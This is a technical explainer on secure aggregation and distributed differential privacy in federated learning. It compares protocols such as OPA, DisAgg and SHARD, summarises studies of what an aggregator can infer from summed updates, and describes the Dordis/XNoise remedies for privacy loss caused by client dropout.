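Some of this traffic is unavoidable. In *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (October 2026), Zhu, Wan and Caire calculate the minimum traffic for protocols that stay secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. They require the protocol to work for any number of dropouts, as long as the clients that remain for the unmasking outnumber those that may collude.

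Each client that counts towards the sum must upload at least as much data as its vector contains. The clients that remain for the unmasking must then send, between them,

(remaining clients) / (remaining clients − colluders)

times the length of one vector. For five clients with six numbers each, of whom two may collude, the minimum is as follows.

| Clients remaining for the unmasking | Numbers each must send | Numbers in total |
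|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |

If two remaining clients were enough to do the unmasking, two colluding clients could unmask anything themselves. Earlier schemes fixed the number of dropouts in advance, so clients sent more data than necessary when fewer dropped out, and the schemes failed when more did. Zhu and colleagues' scheme keeps communication to the minimum in nearly all cases by unmasking in stages. Each client sends two numbers, then one more, then three more, and stops when the aggregator has enough.

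The unmasking step is necessary even when nobody drops out. Suppose the five uploads alone revealed their total. If Chloe's upload arrived after the aggregator had unmasked the sum of the other four, the aggregator could subtract that sum from the total to get Chloe's input.

The clients also need keys before they upload anything. In the example, they must draw at least 90 random numbers and send one another at least 90. With the new scheme, they draw exactly 90 and send 120. In general, its key traffic is less than twice the minimum.

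Protocols whose security relies on hard computational problems can send less data, because a 32-byte seed can replace a mask with a million entries. This saves little in an audit, since eight counts take up no more space than the seed.

### A committee of clients

*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), a design from the bank JPMorgan, needs only one message from most clients in each run. Each client expands a random seed into a mask and sends its masked data and encrypted shares of the seed in the same message. The shares are for a committee, typically 50 other clients drawn at random for that run. Each committee member adds up the shares from the clients whose messages arrived and sends the total to the aggregator. The aggregator reconstructs the sum of the seeds and expands it once into the sum of the masks.

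The last step requires a generator that turns the sum of the seeds into the sum of the masks. Multiplying the seed by public numbers has this property. With the public numbers 2 and 5, modulo 11, Ana's seed 3 gives the mask (6, 4) and Ben's seed 7 gives (3, 2). These add up to (9, 6), which is also the mask for the summed seed, 10. This toy version is insecure, because anyone who learns one entry of a mask can work out the seed. OPA uses seeds of 2,048 numbers and rounds off the low digits of every result, which makes the seed infeasible to recover. The rounding introduces small errors into the sum, so clients scale up their data beforehand and the aggregator rounds the errors away.

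A client that drops out before sending its message is left out of the sum, and no recovery step is needed. The protocol instead relies on committee members to stay online, and fewer than a third of them can be corrupt or missing. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou chose a committee of 50, assuming that 1% of clients are malicious and 1% drop out. If both rates were 10%, at least a third of a random committee of 50 would be corrupt or missing about once in 70 runs. Clients also have to sign their messages. Otherwise the aggregator could replace all but one with encrypted zeros, and the committee would help it unmask the remaining one.

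In a simulation with 1,000 clients and a single number per client, OPA's aggregator took 0.31 seconds, compared with 10.1 for SecAgg+ and 71.3 for the 2017 protocol. The comparison probably overstates OPA's advantage, because Google's own program took only 4.9 seconds for 1,000 clients with vectors 100,000 times as long. That time excludes network delays, but the simulation included only the short delays between devices close together.

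*DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026), a protocol that researchers from Samsung and a Greek institute presented in May, does not use masks. Each client instead splits its data into shares, one for each committee member (the paper calls these members "Aggregators"). The members add the shares they receive and return only the sums, from which the aggregator reconstructs the total. The design assumes that the company's server follows the protocol and draws the committee at random. If clients don't trust it to do so, they need a public source of randomness.

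The researchers compared DisAgg with SecAgg+, LightSecAgg and OPA in a simulation on one machine. They measured computing time but estimated transmission time from typical 5G speeds. DisAgg was the fastest, with OPA close behind for short vectors. DisAgg was 10% faster than OPA with 1,000 entries per client and 3.2 times as fast with 10,000. The largest test had 100,000 clients with 100,000 entries each, and assumed that 10% of clients collude and 10% drop out.

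| Seconds | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 51.0 | 14.0 |
| Client, computing | 27.8 | 6.2 |
| Client, communication | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| Committee member, computing | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| Committee member, communication | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Aggregator, computing | 211.2 | 8.9 |
| Total | 298.3 | 65.3 |

The figure of 3.7 seconds for the committee's communication looks too low. Under the paper's formula, each of the committee's 830 members would download at least 320 megabytes, which takes 16 seconds at the assumed 20 megabytes per second. With that correction, DisAgg would still be faster than OPA, but by a factor of 3.8 instead of 4.6.

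DisAgg's speedup requires committee members to download more data. With a million clients and vectors of a million entries, each member would download over 12 gigabytes in the fastest setting, compared with 32 megabytes under OPA. A larger committee reduces this to 269 megabytes and keeps DisAgg about three times as fast as OPA. Few phone owners would want to download even that much for every round of training.

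### What eight counts cost

Stevens, Near and Skalka (2022), in *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation*, point out that masking is inefficient for short vectors. For a vector of 100 entries, the amount of data a client sends and receives in the 2017 protocol is about the length of its vector multiplied by its number of partners. Sending every partner a share of the data itself would require no more communication. Masking requires less communication only for vectors of around 100,000 entries or more.

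The message sizes of the 2017 protocol explain this. For each partner, a client receives two public keys, sends two shares, receives two, and later returns one to the aggregator. Each key or share takes 32 bytes, for a total of 224 bytes per partner. A vector of a hundred 16-bit entries takes 200 bytes, so a client exchanges slightly more data for each partner than the vector itself contains.

An audit vector of eight four-byte counts is even shorter, at 32 bytes, so the traffic with each partner is seven times the size of the data. The table compares the traffic from keys and shares in both directions for 1,000 clients, excluding signatures and the few dozen bytes that encryption adds to each message.

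| Protocol | Partners per client | Bytes per partner | Keys and shares per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 protocol | 999 | 224 | 224 KB |
| SecAgg+, 50 neighbours | 50 | 224 | 11 KB |
| SecAgg+, 300 neighbours | 300 | 224 | 67 KB |
| OPA | 50 | 2,080 | 104 KB |
| DisAgg | about 60 | 48 | 3 KB |

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou used 50 neighbours per client in their simulation of SecAgg+. Bell and colleagues need 300 for 10,000 clients and a hostile aggregator, so 300 is probably more than 1,000 clients need.

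OPA needs a lot of communication here because it protects 32 bytes of data with a seed of 2,048 numbers at 16 bytes each. With 16 numbers packed into each share, every committee member gets 128 shares. The paper's count is only 64, which fits a seed half as long, but even that would come to 53 KB. A second version of OPA, meant for short inputs, avoids the long seed, but a client needs 1.6 seconds of computing for a single number, compared with 0.03 seconds in the main version. Each further number adds to the 1.6 seconds.

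DisAgg needs the least communication of the four for an audit, although the load on its committee is heaviest when vectors are long. All eight counts fit into one 16-byte share, and the remaining 32 bytes per partner are the committee member's public key. The paper's formulas give a committee size of about 60 if 10% of clients collude, 10% drop out and the chance of either causing a failure is below one in a trillion. The total can be recovered as long as 35 members respond. Each member handles about 45 KB, which any phone can manage, whereas a member would receive about 2 MB under OPA.

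Under Zhu and colleagues' bound, each client must send about 16 KB of keys on average for its 32 bytes of data if 333 of the 1,000 clients may collude and the audit has to survive every possible number of dropouts. DisAgg's clients send less because the protocol needs only enough committee members to stay online and allows a small chance of drawing a bad committee.

Stevens and colleagues' own protocol, SHARD, also secret-shares the data directly. Clients work in small groups, but the group totals stay hidden, unlike in Google's grouped approach. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dina have the labels 1, 0, 1 and 0, and each splits their label into two random-looking parts, or shards, that add up to it modulo 10.

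| | Label | First shard | Second shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Chloe | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Dina | 0 | 6 | 4 |

For the first shard, Ana and Ben form one group and Chloe and Dina form the other, and the aggregator learns the sums 0 and 5. For the second, Ana joins Dina and Ben joins Chloe, and the sums are 8 and 9. The four sums add up to 22, so two people belong to group B. To learn how many of Ana and Ben belong to group B, the aggregator would also need the sum of their second shards, which no group computes.

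In a real run the groups are larger, and their members use secret sharing to hide their shards from one another as well. Stevens and colleagues calculate that with 100 million clients holding 100 numbers each, 5% of clients corrupt and 5% dropping out, each client has to contact 350 others. Dropouts within the planned limit cause no extra work. An audit of that size could measure groups that make up too small a fraction of users to be measured with 1,000 clients.

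For 1,000 clients, none of these amounts is large. A phone that uploads 2 MB per second can send its share of the 224 KB in about a twentieth of a second. The number of rounds matters more, because a phone must stay connected through all four rounds of the 2017 protocol, whereas under OPA or DisAgg most phones can leave after submitting their data. Traffic becomes a problem when the 2017 protocol has to cover many more clients. With 16,384, each would exchange 3.7 MB to deliver its 32 bytes. An organisation with three independent servers can avoid this problem by using PrivFairFL, in which a phone sends them only about 144 bytes for its counts.

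### Adding the counts to a model update

If the operator already uses secure aggregation for training, it can add an audit to the same upload with very little overhead. In the 2017 protocol with 1,024 clients, each masked entry takes 26 bits, so eight counts add 26 bytes to an upload of several megabytes. The counts need no extra keys, shares or rounds. If a phone drops out, both its counts and its model update are lost.

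This suits an operator who wants to track a model's fairness during training. Each phone should test the model it receives before training it further, because otherwise the audit measures a thousand slightly different local models. The test should use records that the phone doesn't train on, since accuracy on training records is a poor measure of how well the model serves the phone's owner.

A separate run is better for a finished model or for a single audit that regulators or the public will rely on, because training rounds reach a narrower set of people. A training round counts only phones that are selected, finish training in time and upload the whole update. An old phone on a slow connection might be able to run a short test and upload a few kilobytes, but not complete a training round.

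In the earlier example, the model works worse on old phones, which are more common in group B, and the true gap is 8 points. Suppose every new phone completes the task, whether it is a short audit or a training round. If nine in ten old phones complete a short audit, the measured gap is 7.8 points. If only half of them complete a training round, the gap measured from the counts appended to that round is 6.3 points.

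Excluding slow clients can help training but bias the audit. Mehmood and colleagues suggest treating phones on 3G as dropouts. In a test with 100 clients training an image classifier, leaving out the slowest 10% made DisAgg faster than OPA and lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points. An operator might well accept that loss for the model, but an audit appended to those rounds would include almost no 3G users, who may be concentrated in one region or income group.

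The sum also excludes committee members' data, because they help with the computation instead of contributing to it. Choosing 60 members at random from 1,000 clients reduces the sample by 6% and causes no bias. If the operator chose only phones with fast connections, the audit would exclude their owners, which could bias the result.

A training round may also have too few clients to audit small groups. Among 500 clients, a group that makes up 1% of users has about five members. The operator can add up counts from many rounds, but the model changes between rounds, so the total describes an average of several models, not the one people will use. Once the operator stops updating the model, it can collect counts over as many rounds as it needs, but there are no longer model updates to attach them to.

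## What an aggregator can still infer from securely aggregated model updates

In each round, secure aggregation lets the aggregator see only the sum of the clients' updates. But federated training can take hundreds of rounds, each with a different set of clients, and a person's group stays the same throughout. An aggregator that compares the sums may therefore be able to work out who belongs to which group. This matters for Juarez and Korolova's audit, which assumes that the training updates reveal nothing.

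### Three sums from three phones

Suppose Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's phones submit the eight wake-word counts from the earlier example, but only two phones take part in each round. The table shows one of the eight totals, the number of wake words detected for group B.

| Round | Phones taking part | Total the aggregator sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben | 6 |
| 2 | Ben, Chloe | 5 |
| 3 | Ana, Chloe | 11 |

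After round 1, the aggregator cannot tell whether the 6 came from Ana's phone, Ben's or both. Each phone took part in two of the three rounds, so the total for all three phones is (6 + 5 + 11)/2 = 11. Round 3 also came to 11 without Ben's phone, so his phone contributed 0. By the same reasoning, Ana's phone contributed 6 and Chloe's 5. Repeating the calculation for the other seven counts confirms that Ben belongs to group A and the other two to group B.

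*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) uses the same pattern of participation to show how a server can recover individual model updates. With N clients, the server needs at least N sums to recover every update. The paper proves that N rounds are almost certainly enough if the server picks clients at random and the selected and unselected clients each make up a fixed share of the population. The proof assumes that a client's update stays the same from round to round.

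The cryptography works as intended in this example. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) includes a proof that its servers learn nothing beyond each round's sum, however many rounds they run. The proof rules out leaks through the secret shares, but an aggregator could still infer Ben's group from the three totals.

Real updates change as the model learns, so an aggregator can't solve for them exactly. It can still estimate each client's average update by linear regression, and the estimate improves with more rounds.

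### Gender in a single update

A model update doesn't list a person's group, so the aggregator would also need a way to infer the group from the update. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues showed that this is possible for gender when the server sees individual updates (*Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, 2021). They trained models to recognise emotions in three collections of speech recordings. The attacker simulated federated training on two of the collections, recorded the updates with each speaker's gender, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier could infer the gender of clients in the third collection. Most of the information about gender came from the model's first layer.

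This is a favourable case for an attacker, because voices often reveal gender and two of the collections had only 10 and 12 speakers. The effect also appears outside speech. *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers* (2021) reports that users' gender and body mass index could be inferred from their updates, and that accuracy was higher the longer each client trained on its own data.

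Secure aggregation would have blocked both attacks in the form tested, since both need individual updates. To get around this, an aggregator would have to combine such a classifier with a comparison of sums across rounds.

### Finding five clients among fifty

Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, used this combination, although for properties other than demographic group. Their server follows the protocol and only keeps records. In each round, it has the model, the summed update and the list of clients that took part. It also has its own data resembling the clients' data, here a tenth of the training images.

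In each round, the server uses its own data to generate updates with and without the property it is looking for. It then finds a weighted sum of an update's entries that separates the two kinds, and uses that sum as the update's score. Because the score is a weighted sum, the score of the aggregated update equals the sum of the clients' scores. Each round therefore gives the server one equation whose unknowns are a single score for each client instead of tens of thousands of update entries. The server estimates each client's average score by regression, giving more weight to rounds in which the score separates the two kinds well, and infers which clients most probably have the property.

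Kerkouche and colleagues ran their experiments on three standard image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). There were 50 clients, ten of whom took part in each of 300 rounds. Five of the 50 had the property. In one test, these five held a particular image in their training data. In two others, they sabotaged the training by reversing their updates or by training the model to make more mistakes.

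Kerkouche and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged clients that have the property with the share of clients with the property that the server flags. If the server finds four of the five clients with the property and wrongly flags one other, the F1 score is 0.8. Flagging all 50 clients without looking at any data would score 0.18, and random guessing does no better on average. The lowest score they report for their method in any scenario is 0.69. In two of the image-membership tests, the score peaked at 0.79 and 0.86. These scores are averages of three runs, but they are so far above chance that luck is unlikely to explain them.

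The method needed about 100 rounds to reach good results with 50 clients. Inference was harder with more clients. An older method, which reconstructs whole updates before classifying them, perfectly identified the clients that trained the model to make mistakes when there were 50 clients, but its score fell to 0.69 with 100 clients and 0.21 with 200. The new method's scores also fell, but by less.

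Kerkouche and colleagues did not test whether a server can infer demographic group, so applying their result to an audit is an extrapolation, but there are good reasons to take it seriously. A person's group can influence all the data on their phone in every round, whereas one image affects a client's update less and less as training progresses. The method also works with any property that a weighted sum can detect in an update.

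Other differences between real people could make the inference less accurate. The clients in the experiments received their images at random, so they differed little except in the property under test. Phone owners also differ in age, language and habits, and these differences persist across rounds, like group membership. More rounds would give the aggregator a better estimate of a client's average score, but that score might reflect the owner's accent more than their sex.

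Regression is also more practical in small populations. An aggregator using regression alone would need at least ten million rounds to determine each phone's average score in a population of ten million, but a medical study with 50 wearable devices could produce enough sums in an afternoon. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) is generally reassuring about property inference but makes an exception for a similar setting, in which a phone's training data consist of its owner's health measurements, so a property of the dataset can be an attribute of the owner.

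### Why larger sums leak less

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, reached a more reassuring result. They measured leakage as mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the sums reduces uncertainty about a client's data. For one round with N clients, they proved that

leakage ≤ d × [C/((N − 1)B) + ½ log(N/(N − 1))],

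where d is the number of independent directions in which updates vary, B is the number of records behind each update, and C is a constant. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N, because the other clients' updates act as noise that hides the target's.

With many records per update, the second term dominates. It is 0.076 bits per direction with ten clients and 0.0007 with 1,000. If updates vary in 1,000 directions, it totals 76 bits per round with ten clients and 0.7 with 1,000. The bound for a whole training run is the one-round bound multiplied by the number of rounds.

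The proof assumes that the server and the clients follow the protocol, that each client computes its update from a single batch of records, and that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. It also requires updates to behave statistically much like Gaussian noise. Elkordy and colleagues note that the theory supporting this assumption excludes many common neural networks. Their experiments also tested longer local training and clients with different kinds of data, which the proof does not cover, and leakage still fell as clients were added. With more than 20 clients and a full pass over the local data, leakage per round was below 0.1% of the information in a client's dataset.

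A leak of 0.1% can still be enough to reveal someone's group. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that one MNIST image contains 567 bits, so a client's 1,200 images contain about 680,000 bits, and 0.1% of that is 680 bits. Recording which of two groups someone belongs to takes at most one bit. The result neither shows nor rules out that this bit is among those that leak.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Kerkouche and colleagues summed only ten updates at a time, and each client took part in about 60 rounds, so small leaks could accumulate. Their weaker results with 100 and 200 clients are consistent with larger populations giving more protection.

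The proof also assumes that all clients draw data from the same distribution. This excludes much of what an audit examines, because women's data then do not differ systematically from men's and the aggregator has no group to detect. The proof also treats the other clients' updates as fresh noise in each round, given the current model. In the three-phone example, the others' contributions are the same every time, so the aggregator can subtract them.

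### People whose updates stand out

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even if a few people are badly exposed. Suppose four phones train a keyboard model and only one owner types in Welsh. If some entries in the update are affected only by Welsh words, those entries are zero for the other three phones, so the sum contains the Welsh typist's values unchanged. Adding a thousand phones whose owners never type in Welsh would not hide those values.

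Elkordy and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that secure aggregation alone does not provide differential privacy at any finite ε, though they considered such cases very unlikely in practice. Two years later, three of them returned to the question in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024). The other clients' updates can serve as privacy noise only if they vary in every direction that the target's update can. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this almost never holds for deep networks, which have far more parameters than they need, and that clients must add noise to get a privacy guarantee.

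The two papers answer different questions. A large sum may reveal little about a typical client, but a privacy guarantee has to cover everyone. Members of small groups are more likely to have unusual data, so in an audit the clients still at risk may well be the people who most need protection.

### An aggregator that treats clients differently

A malicious aggregator can learn more than one that follows the protocol, because it chooses the clients and supplies the model that they train. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that an aggregator can get around secure aggregation by giving clients different versions of the model, so that the sum reveals information about one client's data. The attack works however many clients take part, and it would work even if the secure aggregation protocol were perfect.

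*DIST-FL* (2026) describes how an operator can isolate one client even when aggregation runs in secure hardware, either by controlling which updates enter the hardware or by repeating the aggregation. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, argues more broadly that if people do not trust a company with their data, it makes little sense to trust it to say honestly who is taking part.

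Several checks limit what a malicious server can do:

- Clients can verify that the server has given everyone the same, correctly computed model. Kerkouche and colleagues point to cryptographic protocols that do this without reducing the model's accuracy, at the cost of more computation.
- *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that each client examine the model's parameters statistically before training and look for signs of tampering. This is cheap, but passing the test does not prove that a model is harmless.
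- *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) presents a protocol that reveals an entry of the sum only if enough honest clients contributed to it, even if the server is malicious.

The last of these would withhold the Welsh entries, but the protocol reveals to the server which entries of each client's update are nonzero. In the keyboard example, that list would identify the Welsh speaker even without the values.

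*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that, in tests on federated question-answering language models, a malicious server could still extract information about the distribution of the clients' data from summed updates. According to the paper, stronger protocols that verify the aggregation require substantial resources for models with billions of parameters.

Kerkouche and colleagues consider passive inference a more practical threat than tampering, because a company could lose its reputation if caught tampering but leaves no trace when it analyses its own records. Their inference method can run even after training has ended.

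### Testing Juarez and Korolova's assumption

Neither the security proofs of secure aggregation nor the later analyses show that the summed updates contain no information about a person's group. Juarez and Korolova therefore overstate the protection when they say that an aggregator using it "cannot infer any information" about protected attributes from the updates.

The assumption may still be a reasonable approximation for the deployments they have in mind, because with hundreds of millions of phones, an aggregator that follows the protocol would collect far fewer sums than there are clients. The assumption is much weaker in small populations. Juarez and Korolova's experiment treated 87 recording sessions as clients, and a few hundred rounds with that many clients would give an aggregator several times as many sums as clients. None of the studies above inferred a demographic group from securely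 aggregated updates, so the size of the risk is unknown.

A leak through the updates would improve the aggregator's starting guess about a client, just as knowing that the client's phone is old would, but the audit's ε would still hold. To limit what the updates and the audit answer reveal together, the operator would also have to train with client-level differential privacy, and the privacy budget for training would add to the audit's.

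### Noise, batches and larger cohorts

Client-level noise is the only defence here that limits every kind of inference from the sums, including inference by methods not yet invented. For this protection to hold, the sum must contain enough noise before the aggregator sees it, and the privacy budget must cover all rounds together.

Noise that only defeats known attacks on one update provides less assurance. Gilbert proposes that each client add noise in proportion to the number of clients and reports that known reconstruction attacks then fail. But if a client takes part in 60 rounds with fresh noise each time, averaging its updates reduces the noise almost eightfold without removing the influence of its owner's group.

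A different approach, from So and colleagues, restricts which clients take part together. It divides clients into fixed batches, and each batch takes part as a whole or not at all. If Ana's and Ben's phones always appear together, no combination of rounds can separate their updates. With batches of T clients, the smallest sum the server can isolate covers T clients, however long training lasts. This guarantee assumes that the server follows the batching rule.

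It does not limit what a batch's sum reveals, so a batch whose members all belong to one group is exposed in the same way as the single-group audit totals described earlier. The table assumes two groups of equal size and a 10% chance that any one phone is unavailable.

| Clients per batch | Chance that all are available | Chance that all belong to one group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 6% |
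| 10 | 35% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.0002% |

Larger batches protect better but take part less often, which slows training. Batches also protect less well when one group is small. If group B makes up 1% of clients, 90% of batches of ten have no member of B. If Ana and Ben share a batch and Ben's phone drops out after selection but before its upload, the server must leave out Ana's update too, or the sum will separate her update from his.

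If the population and the number of rounds stay the same, doubling the cohort roughly halves the average leakage per round, but each client takes part twice as often, so the total does not fall under Elkordy and colleagues' bound. The total falls if the operator recruits more clients overall or needs fewer rounds. In one MNIST test, clients that trained on all their local data in each round reached 85% accuracy with about half the total leakage of clients that used a single batch, because they needed fewer rounds.

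Other measures only make inference harder. Keeping some of the model's layers on the phone reduced the accuracy of attribute inference by 10% to 20% in *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers*. Hiding the list of participants may achieve little, because *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) shows that a server can reconstruct the list for up to thousands of clients from statistics on how often each one took part. *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for analysing gene activity, relies on secure aggregation in settings that its tests suggest are safe enough. Such tests cover only the attacks the researchers tried, and a better attack could change the result.

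## How client dropout weakens distributed differential privacy: the Dordis experiments

If the aggregator must never see an exact total, the clients have to add noise before the aggregator removes their masks. Distributed differential privacy splits this noise among the clients, so when a client drops out, its share is missing from the total. Google's 2017 protocol recovers the missing client's masks but does not replace the missing noise.

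### A hundredth of the noise from each phone

Suppose 100 phones take part in an audit that counts the members of group B, and the operator wants the total to have noise with a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10). The variances of independent noise add up, so each phone adds noise with a variance of 1.

The masks work on whole numbers, so the noise must be a whole number too. One suitable kind is Skellam noise, the difference between two Poisson-distributed random counts. At a variance of 1, about 47% of phones add nothing, 21% add 1, 21% subtract 1, and the rest change their value by more. This noise would hardly hide a single label, so each person's protection depends on the masks and on the other phones' noise. In *Counting on Dummies* (2026), a design for private sums, each client also adds a share of the noise, and secure aggregation hides the individual reports.

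The sum of several clients' Skellam noise is also Skellam noise, so the operator can easily calculate the privacy protection for any number of clients. Noise from a whole-number version of the normal distribution lacks this property. In *SoK*, a review of systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) report that when 10,000 clients each add very little of this noise, the bound on the privacy loss can be a million times larger than with Skellam noise.

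If 40 of the 100 phones drop out, the remaining 60 portions of noise have a total variance of 60, and the standard deviation falls from 10 to 7.7. One person's label still changes the count by 1, which is now 0.129 standard deviations instead of the planned 0.100. The signal-to-noise ratio for one person's contribution therefore rises by 29%.

For normally distributed noise and an ε of at most 1, the review gives the formula

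ε = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × sensitivity / standard deviation.

With δ at 0.00001, the planned ε of 0.48 rises to 0.63. In general, the actual ε equals the planned ε divided by the square root of the share of clients that stay. A dropout rate of 10% raises ε by 5%, and a rate of 80% more than doubles it.

Besides weakening the survivors' privacy, dropout makes the audit less useful because its result is relatively less precise. If group B had 30 of the 100 phones and has 18 of the remaining 60, the noise has grown from 33% to 43% of the group's size.

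The aggregator could add the missing noise itself. This would restore the planned protection against people who read the published count, but the aggregator would already have seen a total with too little noise. If clients trust the aggregator with exact sums, an operator can avoid this problem by having the aggregator recover those sums and then add all the noise, as *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) does.

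### From 6 to 8.6 with real phone traces

Jiang, Wang and Chen (2024) measured in *Dordis* how much client dropout weakens privacy during training. They first posted the work in 2022 as *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, with the system named Hyades.

The Dordis experiments used availability records from a dataset of 136,000 mobile devices to simulate 100 clients, chosen from users whose availability changed often. The clients trained an image classifier, with 16 selected in each round. Training lasted 150 rounds on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 300 rounds on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred. The planned client-level budget was ε = 6 for the whole training run, but because of the missing noise, the actual ε was 8.6 on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 on CIFAR-100. The factor e^ε therefore rose from about 400 to about 5,400 and 2,700, respectively.

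In a second set of tests, Jiang and colleagues made clients drop out randomly at a fixed rate. The table gives the results for a rate of 40%, again with a planned ε of 6.

| Task | Clients | Rounds | δ | Actual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 1,000 | 50 | 0.001 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 150 | 0.01 | 8.2 |
| Reddit (predicting the next word) | 200 | 50 | 0.005 | 8.7 |

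These increases of 37% to 45% are larger than the 29% in the audit example because ε grows faster when it is already large. A standard approximation for repeated normal noise is

ε ≈ ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)),

where ρ is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise. For small budgets the square root dominates, but for large ones the first term matters as well. On CIFAR-10, the planned ε of 6 corresponds to a ρ of 1.23. Dividing this by 0.6 gives 2.06, and ε becomes 8.2, the same as the measured value.

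Real deployments may lose much less privacy. At the average dropout of 6% to 10% that Google's engineers reported for their system, the approximation gives an ε of about 6.2 to 6.4. The phones in the first experiment were unusually unreliable, and on CIFAR-10 their dropout weakened privacy slightly more than a steady dropout rate of 40% did.

Privacy loss also depends on how dropout is spread across rounds. Each round adds to ρ in inverse proportion to the share of clients that stay, so a round that loses 80% of its clients adds five times as much as planned. If half the rounds lose nobody and the other half lose 80%, the average dropout is still 40%, but the approximation gives an ε of 12, compared with 8.2 when every round loses 40%. An operator should therefore track the noise in every round.

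Even without dropout, the planned guarantee is weaker than its ε suggests. Jiang and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of clients, which is large enough to allow a method that publishes one random client's data in full. Their method does not do this, but δ is usually far smaller, according to Capano and colleagues. At a δ of 0.00001, the noise planned for CIFAR-10 would correspond to an ε of nearly 9, by the same approximation.

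### Stopping early or planning for the worst

An operator can stop training when the privacy budget runs out, or it can guess the dropout rate in advance and have every client add extra noise to compensate. A guess of 50% doubles the variance of each client's noise, and a guess of 80% multiplies it by five. Jiang and colleagues tried both approaches with the phone traces.

| Remedy | CIFAR-10: ε | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: ε | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
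|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 60.7% | 7.9 | 32.7% |
| Stop when ε reaches 6 | 6.0 | 41.0% | 6.0 | 26.5% |
| Plan for 20% dropout | 7.2 | 60.7% | 6.4 | 30.4% |
| Plan for 50% dropout | 5.1 | 60.3% | 4.6 | 27.5% |
| Plan for 80% dropout | 2.3 | 56.3% | 2.1 | 5.9% |

Stopping early lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 20 points. Planning for 50% dropout lowered it by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, but by 5.2 points on CIFAR-100. Planning for 80% made the CIFAR-100 model nearly useless. An estimate of 20% was too low for both datasets, and training exceeded the privacy budget.

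The best guess therefore depends on both the task and the phones. To find it by trial and error, an operator would have to train on the clients' data several times, and each run would use up more of the privacy budget.

### Adding too much noise and removing the excess

Dordis avoids guessing how many clients will drop out by using a scheme called XNoise. Every client adds enough noise for the worst dropout the operator wants to tolerate. Once it is clear which clients remain, they reveal just enough of their noise for the aggregator to subtract the excess.

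This works because each client builds its noise from several independent parts. Jiang and colleagues illustrate it with four clients, here called Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dina, of whom up to two may drop out. With the paper's figures multiplied by 12 to give whole numbers, the total noise needs a variance of 12. If only two clients stayed, each would have to supply 6. Each client therefore adds noise with a variance of 6, made up of parts with variances of 3, 1 and 2.

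| Clients that stay | Variance before removal | Parts each survivor reveals | Variance each survivor keeps | Final variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 3 | 3 × 6 = 18 | 2 | 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| 2 | 2 × 6 = 12 | None | 6 | 2 × 6 = 12 |

Suppose Dina's phone drops out before its upload. The aggregator adds up the masked values from the other three, removes the masks and obtains a total with a noise variance of 18. Ana, Ben and Chloe each reveal the part of their noise with variance 2. The aggregator subtracts these three parts, leaving a noise variance of 12. It never learns the parts that stay in the total.

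The same construction works for any number of clients. With n clients and a target variance of σ², the first part has a variance of σ²/n. For each further dropout k that the operator wants to tolerate, the client adds another part with variance

σ² / ((n − k + 1)(n − k)).

This is the difference between σ²/(n − k) and σ²/(n − k + 1), the variance each survivor must supply after k and k − 1 dropouts. The first part and the next k parts therefore add up to σ²/(n − k). In the audit of 100 phones with a tolerance of 40, each phone would add a total variance of 100/60 = 1.67. If ten phones left, each survivor would keep 100/90 = 1.11, and the 90 survivors would together supply exactly 100.

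For a model with millions of parameters, each part of the noise is a list of millions of numbers. As with the masks, a phone generates this list from a 32-byte seed and only has to send the seed. In an earlier scheme by Chunghun Baek and colleagues, each survivor drew new noise of the right size and sent the difference between the new noise and the old. The survivors had to send this difference in full, because the aggregator could have used the seeds for the old and new noise to remove all the noise. For a model with 500 million parameters, this adds 1,192 MB per survivor in every round, compared with 0.6 MB for XNoise with 100 clients.

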